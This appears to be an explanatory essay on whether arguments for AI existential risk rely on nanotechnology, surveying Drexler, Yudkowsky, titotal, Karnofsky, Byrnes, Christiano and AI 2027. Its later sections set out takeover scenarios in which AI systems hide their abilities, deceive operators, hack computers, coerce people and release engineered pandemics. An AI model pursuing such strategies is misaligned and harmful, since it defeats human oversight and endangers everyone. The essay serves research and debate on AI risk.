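# Does the case for AI existential risk depend on nanotechnology?

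## AI takeover, molecular nanotechnology and what a crux is

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. People who fear a takeover consider it an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In some of the best-known accounts of how a takeover might happen, the AI invents molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines and products by placing molecules in exact positions with molecule-sized tools. Nobody has built this technology, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible. Other accounts rely instead on engineered disease, robots, money or hacking. Researchers therefore disagree about how much the case for worrying about AI depends on nanotechnology, and about whether evidence against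 nanomachines is also evidence against the risk.

### The takeover argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a version of the argument for AI existential risk with six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build and afford powerful AI systems that plan and act; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems, which pursue what their makers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

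Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, condenses the same reasoning to four steps. First, very capable AI is developed. Second, some of it has goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. Third, it seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. Fourth, it succeeds in gaining that power. The dispute about nanotechnology concerns only the fourth step.

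Critics contest the earlier steps as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an AI system achieve many of its goals, the system would not necessarily take power regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument depends on AI systems wanting power enough to permanently ruin humanity to get it, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to establish this. Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on misalignment and power-seeking in 2023, called it "concerning but inconclusive". Readers who are convinced by Thorstad need not consider nanotechnology, since it hardly matters what weapons an AI could build if no AI would want to use them. People who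 argue about nanotechnology mostly grant the first three steps, at least for the sake of discussion, and ask how the fourth would happen.

People's estimates of the risk depend on that step to different degrees. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and in 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent. If someone who shared that estimate learned that nanomachines are impossible, and halved their probability of full disempowerment while leaving the other premises alone, their total would fall to 2.5 per cent. It would stay at 5 per cent if they had always expected AI to take over by other means.

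Some proponents present the question of how AI would kill us separately from the rest of their case. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group that has warned about AI for two decades), split the subject into five questions: how AI systems get smarter, whether they can, why they would want strange things, why they would then kill us, and how they would do it. Nanotechnology is part of the last question.

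### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He starts from the idea that soil, strawberries, houses and smoke differ in how their atoms are arranged, and that technology is fundamentally a way of arranging atoms. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he writes that people have gone from chipping flint to machining aluminium for spaceships, yet "we still use primitive methods".

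He wanted to replace those methods with "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms into chosen stable patterns. GiveWell, which researches where donors' money does the most good, quotes his claim that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist" in its 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. Drexler concedes in the same book as that claim that assemblers could not build everything, and he regards this early analysis as less certain than the one he published later.

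Drexler's later analysis, *Nanosystems* (1992), is a technical book that shares material with his doctoral thesis at MIT. Its central idea is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that the bond forms there. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift about in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet. A nanofactory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, would contain arrays of such devices with their own motors and gearboxes. It would take in simple molecules made from common elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon, follow a data file as a 3D printer does, and build finished objects, including more nanofactories. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes this to lay readers as an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, only a million times smaller and a million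 times faster. Drexler founded the institute, so this is an advocate's description.

According to GiveWell, Drexler projected that each device would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and carry out more than a million operations a second. The whole system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its productive capital in the same time.

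Little of this resembles what laboratories now call nanotechnology. Drexler wrote in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he introduced the word in 1986, whereas *Nanotechnology*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits Norio Taniguchi with coining it in 1974. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at sizes of about 1 to 100 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes meet that definition, as does DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. Neither lets anyone manufacture large objects under programmed control. The 2015 federal budget gave the initiative more than $1.5 billion, but GiveWell found no focused effort towards Drexler's goal within it. News of progress in "nanotechnology" is therefore usually about materials or instruments, and may have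 no bearing on nanofactories.

Scientists never agreed on whether Drexler's version could work. Between 2001 and 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in print that basic physical principles ruled out Drexler's assemblers. Britain's Royal Society reported finding nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines could exist, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It did not trust them to predict what future factories could do, but it recommended funding experiments. By 2015 GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of the claim that such assemblers could work.

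The proposal frightened people mainly because the machines could make more of themselves. At Drexler's figure of one doubling every 10,000 seconds, one kilogram of factory would become about 400 kilograms after a day and about 60,000 tonnes after three, given enough energy and raw material. Self-copying machines do not have to be small. The post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites an estimate that full-sized robotic factories could double in about five weeks, and treats such factories as enough to replace human civilisation. But that is about 300 times slower than Drexler's figure, and a growing robot industry is much harder to overlook than molecular machines.

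Drexler himself raised fears about self-replicating nanomachines, and he later tried to calm them. In a 1986 passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he described artificial "bacteria" that out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute announced under the headline *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). According to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacture does not need self-replicating machines. In Times Higher Education he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction".

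According to GiveWell, Drexler thinks runaway replicators could not arise by accident and would take deliberate design. This should reassure people worried about careless engineers, but it is much less reassuring if the worry is a misaligned AI, which in the feared scenario is a deliberate and very able designer. Fast growth doesn't depend on runaway replicators either, since a desktop nanofactory could still produce other nanofactories.

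### What makes a belief a crux

A belief is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the conclusion in dispute. Suppose Anna says she won't buy an old house because she thinks the cellar is damp, and a surveyor then finds that the cellar is dry. Her belief about the damp was a crux if she now agrees to buy the house, but not if she still refuses.

She may have meant the damp only as an example of why she thinks old houses always cost more than you expect. Learning that this cellar is dry would then barely reduce her worry, because she never based it on the cellar. Or the damp may have been enough by itself to put her off the house, but so was the motorway at the end of the garden. In that case, she would still be put off if the cellar turned out to be dry. A sufficient reason is a crux only when there is no other sufficient reason for the same conclusion.

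People easily confuse these in the case of nanotechnology. An AI that could quickly and quietly build self-replicating nanofactories would plausibly have the means to take over, so nanotechnology looks like a sufficient reason to expect the fourth step to hold. Whether that step would fail without nanotechnology depends on whether a conventional route, using existing kinds of technology, would also be enough.

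Whether something is a crux also depends on the person and the conclusion. Anna's husband may care only about the motorway. The state of the cellar might determine whether Anna pays the asking price, but not whether she buys at all.

### The exchange of 2023

People were asking whether the AI argument needs nanotechnology before the debate that made the question prominent. LessWrong's *Nanotechnology* index lists a June 2013 post called "For FAI: Is 'Molecular Nanotechnology' putting our best foot forward?" (FAI stands for friendly AI) and an April 2023 post called "AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech". On 29 September 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long post on LessWrong about "diamondoid bacteria". The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, who used it for nanomachines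 that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) might use to kill everyone. In chemistry, diamondoids are cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but nanotechnology advocates apply the word to any very stiff, strongly bonded material. titotal traced the research behind the idea and found that it had stalled.

Veedrac (in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*) liked much of the discussion but thought it missed its target, because the post dealt almost entirely with what human researchers could achieve in the near term and returned to AI only in a brief aside. titotal answered that the post was meant to investigate one proposed way for an AI to kill people, not to debunk AI risk as a whole. Veedrac replied that nanotechnology was "not a crux", since neither Yudkowsky nor Veedrac thought the danger depended on it. Veedrac, who was more sceptical of nanotechnology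 than Yudkowsky, expected practical obstacles to push an AI towards simple things that work, such as conventional biotechnology. Veedrac's advice to anyone who did consider nanotechnology a crux was to test that belief before looking for cleverer arguments about nanomachines.

In the same thread, a commenter called faul_sname described nanotechnology as "load bearing" for one particular story, in which AI kills everyone with no warning and no visible preparation. An AI needs chips, which come from long supply chains that depend on people. If it could build nanofactories, it could make its own computing hardware, and striking early might then be its best course. But the story fails if building the first nanofactory takes a long series of slow, expensive experiments, each depending on the one before, because the preparation would take longer and people would have a chance to notice it. faul_sname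 added that none of this makes human civilisation invulnerable.

The people GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought a dangerous advance in molecular nanotechnology was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it came out of a secret "Manhattan Project". In the scenario where an AI takes over without warning, the AI runs such a project itself, and there is very little for anyone to see.

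The two commenters disagree less than they seem to. Veedrac was considering whether AI endangers humanity at all, while faul_sname was considering whether humanity would end suddenly and without a fight. A person could accept both comments and hold that nanotechnology is a crux for a sudden end but not for the danger itself.

The arguments since then fall into three broad positions. The first is that nanotechnology only illustrates what a superintelligence could do, so refuting that example would not refute the case for existential risk. The second is that conventional means such as engineered disease, robots, hacking and money would be enough for a takeover, whether or not nanomachines are possible. The third is that a takeover might succeed without nanomachines, but a sudden one, with no warning and no opposition, depends on them.

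## The view that nanotechnology only illustrates what a superintelligence could do

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by one means or another. Their writings mostly present nanotechnology as an example, although in places their argument relies on it more than it would on an example.

### Point 2 of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work) to kill everyone. His second point opens with the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonably fast way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, would not find it difficult to gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

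That phrase combines the ability to defeat people with the ability to do without them afterwards. An AI that could kill everyone but still needed engineers to keep its power stations running would have only the first.

Yudkowsky then gives his usual "concrete example", which is nanotechnology. The AI orders custom proteins by email and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds stronger machines. These copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the 2023 post that started the exchange on LessWrong, titotal notes that Drexler also proposed a biological first stage.

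Yudkowsky calls this story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well, not that he predicts events would go this way. He also recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says that fewer of them have raised this objection since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. This is a fair point against those critics, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

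The essay's next point supports reading nanotechnology as one example among several. Yudkowsky lists kinds of AI so dangerous that people would have to get the AI's goals right on the first try. Some could build a nanosystem, but he also includes an AI that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could manipulate people as if they were machinery.

Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to show roughly how powerful a safe AI would have to be, not how an AI would kill people. He thinks that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is to have it build nanomachines that destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. It wouldn't be feasible to train the AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so its skill and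 its good behaviour would both have to carry over from easier tasks to one it had never practised. This is part of his case that making AI safe is very hard. If nanomachines turned out to be impossible, he would need another measure of how powerful a protective AI must be, and if that measure were less demanding, the problem might look easier.

Bensinger's 2023 list of ten basic reasons for concern makes the general argument with hardly any mention of nanotechnology. He argues that an AI far better than people at every science would gain a decisive advantage over them. Citing Soares, he describes AI disasters as disjunctive, meaning that many separate paths lead to them and blocking one leaves the others open. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because a rocket launch also needs many things to go right at once, and NASA's launches usually succeed.

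### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky argues for his "lower bound" by saying that people can already see that machines much better than living cells are physically possible, and that such machines would be enough to defeat humanity. He reasons that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out how to build what physics allows, so it could do at least this much, and probably something more effective that nobody has thought of.

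Yudkowsky and Soares set out the evidence in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with living cells, which already contain working machines. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use as fuel, has a rotor that a flow of protons turns much as water turns a mill wheel. Kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Algae show that tiny self-copying factories are possible. They are solar-powered and about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and many can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes read genetic instructions and build whatever protein the instructions specify.

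The two authors then argue that cells are far from the best that physics allows, because evolution works by small accidental changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. If an improvement needs five genes together and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. Evolution therefore rarely finds improvements that need several simultaneous changes, whereas an engineer can change several parts of a design at once.

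The argument about bonds is that a better design might use strong bonds where proteins rely on weak forces. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold the chain together, but the folds are kept in place mostly by much weaker forces, which Yudkowsky compares to static cling. In the supplement, he and Soares put the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms at about half an attojoule (a billionth of a billionth of a joule), and the weak forces at no more than a tenth of that. They think evolution favoured loosely held molecules because a small mutation in one often produces a slightly different molecule that still works. A designer who doesn't depend on mutations could use dense, diamond-like bonding throughout.

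Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how much room for improvement there might be with an artificial red blood cell designed in 1998 by Rob Freitas, who writes on medical uses of nanotechnology. The cell would be a diamond or corundum pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across, and Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design may not work, but they see little significance in the failure of any particular design because an engineer needs only one that works.

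titotal disputed the chemistry in a follow-up post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Proteins are full of covalent bonds, and a protein that unfolds when heated will often fold up again as it cools, because the chain has survived. Enzymes also do their work by being flexible, and titotal blames the stiffness of diamond for the failure of attempts to build machines from it. Strong bonds can be a nuisance as well. A molecular tool has to let go of each part after placing it, and titotal compares one that grips too tightly to a bricklayer with superglue on his gloves.

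Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. But he conceded that this doesn't explain why bone is weaker than diamond, since bone's individual bonds are about as strong as diamond's and it is weaker mainly because its crystals are irregular. By the end, the two agreed that Drexler's machines would be dangerous if they worked. They still disagreed about whether the machines would work, which the strength of diamond doesn't settle.

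A biologist raised a broader difficulty in 2013, in the comments on *For FAI*, a LessWrong post about whether nanotechnology was a good way to present the AI argument. The biologist wrote that life shows that molecular machinery can exist, but also what such machinery tends to be like. Cells build with a few dozen standard parts, in water, with errors at every stage, and use a great deal of energy to hold themselves together. Another commenter answered that birds would have been a poor guide to jets. But that analogy also supports the biologist's point, since jets, unlike birds, depend on concentrated fuel and a large industry.

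Even if better machines are possible, it doesn't follow that an AI could build them soon. Physics can give a lower bound on what could eventually be built. A lower bound on what the first superintelligence could build within a year or two, using the computers and laboratories it finds, also depends on how many experiments the work would take. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference. Their "best guess" is that an early superintelligence could build the machines, because they regard the problem as mainly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. If titotal is right, nanomachines could be possible and still not be a lower bound on what an AI could do in the time available.

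Past predictions suggest the same caution. The supplement praises a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. Storage has since moved much closer to the density he calculated, but a modern memory card still holds only about a fifty-seventh as much information as his speck, in a larger space. Feynman worked out what was possible but didn't say when it would happen. Yudkowsky did predict a date for molecular nanotechnology in 1999, which titotal quotes as "no later than 2010", but the technology had not arrived by then.

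### How the example has changed

When Yudkowsky made that guess, he thought human scientists might soon build nanomachines. In his later stories, an AI invents them. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" came later still, about two years before titotal wrote about it.

Yudkowsky replied under titotal's post that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis, and that he now preferred to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal thought this phrase was worse. All bacteria contain huge numbers of covalent bonds, so it doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from ordinary germs, and it gives readers nothing to look up. When someone suggested that Yudkowsky should just say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", titotal welcomed the wording as an accurate description of what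 Yudkowsky believes.

That wording is more honest but also much harder to check, because it no longer specifies a material. In the same discussion, people gave much lower odds for diamondoid devices than for powerful devices of any material. One commenter guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of somebody eventually building a very powerful nanofactory-like device, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would consist of diamondoid. titotal, the leading critic of the diamondoid story, put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible at all between 0 and 10 per cent, but was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. titotal had no idea how impressive such a thing could be.

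By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had taken nanotechnology out of their main story. The second part of their book describes Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, Sable kills off humanity with a form of cancer engineered in a laboratory. The book's pandemic comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's note on its video version of the story. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest preparing for such an AI by having DNA laboratories check orders for known dangers and by making the internet much more secure, which are both defences against conventional routes.

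They left nanotechnology out deliberately. In the supplement they write that their expectations about it are not "critical to the argument", and that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could bring instant victory. But they still think a superintelligence would most likely develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that people would then simply lose. They say the kind of machines Drexler described could double in number every hour, so an AI with a few months' lead might destroy every competitor.

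The book therefore supports the claim that nanotechnology was only an example, but its own scenario shows something different. In "AGI Ruin" everybody dies within the same second, whereas a disease that arrives in waves leaves survivors who know that something terrible is happening, even if they don't know what is behind it. The fourth step is also still disputed without nanotechnology. Lawfare's review of the book lists questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

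### What could take nanotechnology's place

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that other technologies could substitute for nanotechnology, conceding more to the sceptics at each step. It starts by defending Drexler, though its author claims to know little about physics. It argues that a proof of impossibility would have to cover every one of the many possible designs for molecular machines, and that no consensus of physicists supports such a proof.

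Next, the author supposes that biology is already as good as molecular machinery can be. Nanomachines can still build large and complicated things, because human beings are made of nanomachines and have built power stations. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for a great many blueprints. An AI might therefore design organisms that build power plants and chip factories as naturally as termites build mounds. These organisms wouldn't double in days, as the grey-goo machines would, but their spores might multiply very quickly.

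Finally, the author sets aside engineered life too and relies on the robotic factories discussed earlier, with their five-week doubling time. All three technologies must be able to reproduce themselves without human help. The author thinks that if any one of them is feasible, an AI could replace industrial civilisation and would no longer need people.

This is a better answer to titotal than an engineered disease would be, because it covers both of the abilities in Yudkowsky's general claim. A disease might kill people, but it can't make chips. One commenter under the post fully expects robotic factories to work, but points out that an AI limited to them would have to build mines, factories and ships in plain view. If it were only slightly superhuman, people might get "two or three shots at alignment". That matters because Yudkowsky writes in "AGI Ruin" that practically all of the danger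 comes from having only one try. Another commenter doubts that an early superintelligence, running on the chips of its time, would be clever enough to design either nanomachines or engineered organisms. It might have to build many more chips first, which could take years.

People sometimes defend the general claim by counting routes. A commenter on *For FAI* said there were a dozen powerful technologies an AI might use, so it would very probably succeed with at least one. If twelve independent routes each had a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 93 per cent. But the routes aren't independent. Almost all of them require the AI to avoid being stopped while it prepares, and many require a long series of physical experiments. If every route shared a requirement that the AI had only a 50 per cent chance of meeting, its total chance of success could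 not exceed 50 per cent, however many routes there were.

### The charge that nobody could test the claim

If Yudkowsky can replace every refuted example with another, it is hard to see what could count against his position. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* asked what would count as evidence that a superintelligence cannot do something.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, bring a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize the claim that AI systems trained by present methods will have alien goals, and don't discuss nanotechnology. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about existing systems. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its goals were.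 Barnett and his co-authors reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay answered that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behaviour in question won't appear until AI is very capable. This is even clearer for the fourth step, since nobody can watch a superintelligence try to take over and then revise the theory. It is also legitimate to predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. For example, you can be sure of losing to a chess computer without knowing which moves will beat you. But that confidence is justified by chess computers' record of beating a great many people, and no superintelligence has any record yet.

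Evidence can also test some of the premises behind the general claim. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing of new technology to take little time, and people can learn something about this from how laboratory research goes as AI takes over more of it. They also expect a sharp divide between AI that is too weak to defeat humanity and AI that is certain to succeed. Barnett and colleagues dispute this. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either, and they expect a long period in which people can watch moderately powerful AIs and correct what goes wrong. If that period comes and AIs repeatedly fail at the less ambitious parts of a takeover, Yudkowsky's confidence should fall too, whichever technology he then uses as his example. How far it should fall depends on how much the remaining routes to takeover have in common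 with the ones that failed.

### The charge that the example puts scientists off

*For FAI* is a complaint by someone who worked in materials science and was already convinced that AI was dangerous. The writer said that casual talk of molecular nanotechnology set off "every crackpot alarm I have" and made it awkward to share writing about AI with colleagues. Adding nanotechnology to a story about AI makes it feel more plausible, even though the two together can't be more likely than AI alone, and the writer considered nanotechnology much less likely than AI. The writer also thought the detail was unnecessary, since an AI that was better than people at planning could take control by making friends, rigging elections and killing its enemies.

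The materials scientist compared building with molecules to making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. Twelve years later, Yudkowsky and Soares made almost the same comparison in their supplement, but only for ordinary chemistry. They wrote that mechanosynthesis would be like picking up each brick and putting it where you want it. The materials scientist had doubted whether anything could pick up molecules that way.

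In his exchange with titotal, Yudkowsky explained why he had kept using the example. He thinks many people half-believe that living things must be soft, and that tougher artificial organisms won't occur to them until they see the mechanical reason flesh is weaker than diamond. titotal replied that the point could be made without saying anything false, and wrote a two-sentence version to show how. A protein engineer in the same thread thought static cling was a pretty good analogy, so not every specialist reacts badly. Nobody in these discussions offers more than personal impressions of how scientists respond. Yudkowsky and Soares have moved the analysis from the book to its website, though the reason they give is that their argument doesn't need it.

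## The view that conventional means would be enough

Many people who worry about AI takeover leave nanotechnology out of their thinking. Some of them believe that AI could defeat humanity with existing kinds of technology. Others believe that nanomachines would come too late to matter, because weaker AI systems would already have taken over or transformed the world. Someone can hold either belief without the other, and different evidence would count against each.

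### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes only that AI can do whatever a skilled person can do while working remotely from a computer. He thinks such systems could win by outnumbering people. He mentions nanotechnology only in a footnote, which refers readers to someone else's discussion of it.

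Karnofsky supposes that AI systems, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would succeed. He points out that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the size of the world's working-age population.

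This number is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same training run would provide enough computing for only 30 million copies. But he points out that using her central assumptions throughout would give more than 300 million, because training would also need much more computing. He expects the population to grow quickly whatever its starting size. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same machines, until there were billions of them.

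People could still switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, so in his scenario the AIs first need a place where their computers are safe, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or deceive the company that runs them about what its servers are doing. From there they could build up robots and weapons, and hack into other people's computer systems, until they could defeat everyone else. Governments might hesitate to attack a headquarters because of the danger, as they do with many small countries.

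Keeping human-level AI scarce might not help, because a great many computers would then be available to any AI that escaped. Karnofsky's colleague Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

The argument depends heavily on the AIs coordinating. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies' AIs would hold one another in check, and answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to join forces against people. That is true, but it again assumes that they coordinate. If one company's AIs rebelled and the others stayed loyal, the 300 million copies might face several hundred million equally capable opponents. The copies would also run in data centres that people supply with electricity and spare parts, so they would have to stay hidden or protected until they could do that work themselves.

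### Byrnes's argument without nanotechnology

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a much stronger AI and a much shorter campaign. In a LessWrong exchange, he granted for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist. He still expected a misaligned superintelligence to win if it appeared in a world like today's and needed only about one computer chip to do one person's work.

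Byrnes thinks such an AI could earn or steal a great deal of money and break into most of the world's computer systems within days or weeks. Copies of it would then run all over the world, and could hire people or persuade, threaten or trick them into helping. The AI would mainly use these people to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence and to release new pandemics. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI could rebuild it, starting with a few robots that scavenged solar panels and chips. Byrnes adds that none of this requires nanotechnology, unless viruses count.

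The commenter Byrnes was arguing with objected mainly to the rebuilding. Robots and chips depend on long supply chains, and the commenter expected the electricity grid to fail within days of a collapse, leaving the AI without power. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that everyone died at once, leaving a single AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each chip and solar panel the robots salvaged could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years, so the AI would have plenty of time to work out how to make new chips. The commenter hadn't noticed that Byrnes's AI did not need the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly".

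Byrnes and the commenter still disagreed about how much the delay matters. The commenter thought that killing people was the easier part of a takeover, and that automating enough of the economy to do without them would take months or years, during which people could catch and restrain misbehaving AIs. Byrnes pointed out that Stalin had become dictator of the Soviet Union with merely human intelligence, even though his colleagues could in principle have stopped him. The commenter replied that Stalin had been patient, had already held a powerful office, and had taken over an existing state and its industry, and expected an AI to succeed in the same way, if one ever did.

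By the end, neither of them was claiming that humanity would be safe if nanomachines were impossible. But Byrnes's argument depends on two factual claims about conventional technology: that an AI could use engineered disease to destroy human resistance, and that it could keep itself running afterwards.

### Christiano's argument from order in time

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a different reason to ignore nanotechnology in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin". He thinks the first dangerous AI is very unlikely to be extraordinarily powerful, though he accepts that something like Yudkowsky's story would happen if someone were handed a misaligned AI that powerful today.

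Christiano argues that companies reward AI systems for doing impressive things, so training tends to weed out any system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike. He therefore expects a series of increasingly capable systems to come before any AI that can develop nanomachines. By the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanomachines, he writes, earlier systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development. The AI that can build nanomachines would then arrive in a world that humans no longer controlled or that was much better prepared.

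A commenter in the 2023 thread about diamondoid bacteria made the same point. The commenter thought it plausible that a superintelligence could design nanomachines with hardly any experiments, but mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would already have made humanity obsolete. The argument therefore holds even if nanomachines turn out to be easy for a superintelligence, as long as they are hard for everything that comes before it.

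It also doesn't settle whether optimism is justified. Another LessWrong commenter expected that, by the time AI could make nanomachines as good as living cells, people might be able to copy their minds into computers, where no virus could kill them. Somebody else imagined that well-behaved superintelligences would already be building their own nanosystems, so a misaligned latecomer would have no long-term chance against them, though it might still do terrible damage. Christiano sees the earlier systems as a source of danger as well as protection. In the comments under his post, he put the risk of losing control to AI at about 20 per cent and the risk of extinction a little lower.

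Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He thinks letting AI control military robots might bring the coup forward, but by less than a year compared with a world in which AI only does research.

Christiano's argument depends most on how much time passes between one level of ability and the next. If AI improves over many years, weaker systems will have time to transform medicine, computer security and defence. In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debate whether human-level AI could lead to tens of billions of superintelligences within about a year. Patel has been sceptical because he expects shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow progress. If the jump took only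 a year, weaker systems would still come first, but governments and laboratories would have very little time to use their discoveries. Christiano himself sees a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within months.

His claim about training also has a gap. Companies can weed out AIs that hide their abilities, but only on tasks the companies set. An AI could excel at programming and drug design without revealing how well it could plan a takeover, because nobody had rewarded it for showing that skill.

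### The means used in detailed scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month account of how AI might develop. In the catastrophic one of its two endings, an American company's most advanced AI secretly pursues its own goals and designs a successor that is loyal to it. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, lets the new AI direct a rapidly growing robot industry. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal at humanity's expense, which their governments take for a peace agreement. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone without nanomachines, using engineered disease and then drones to hunt down survivors.

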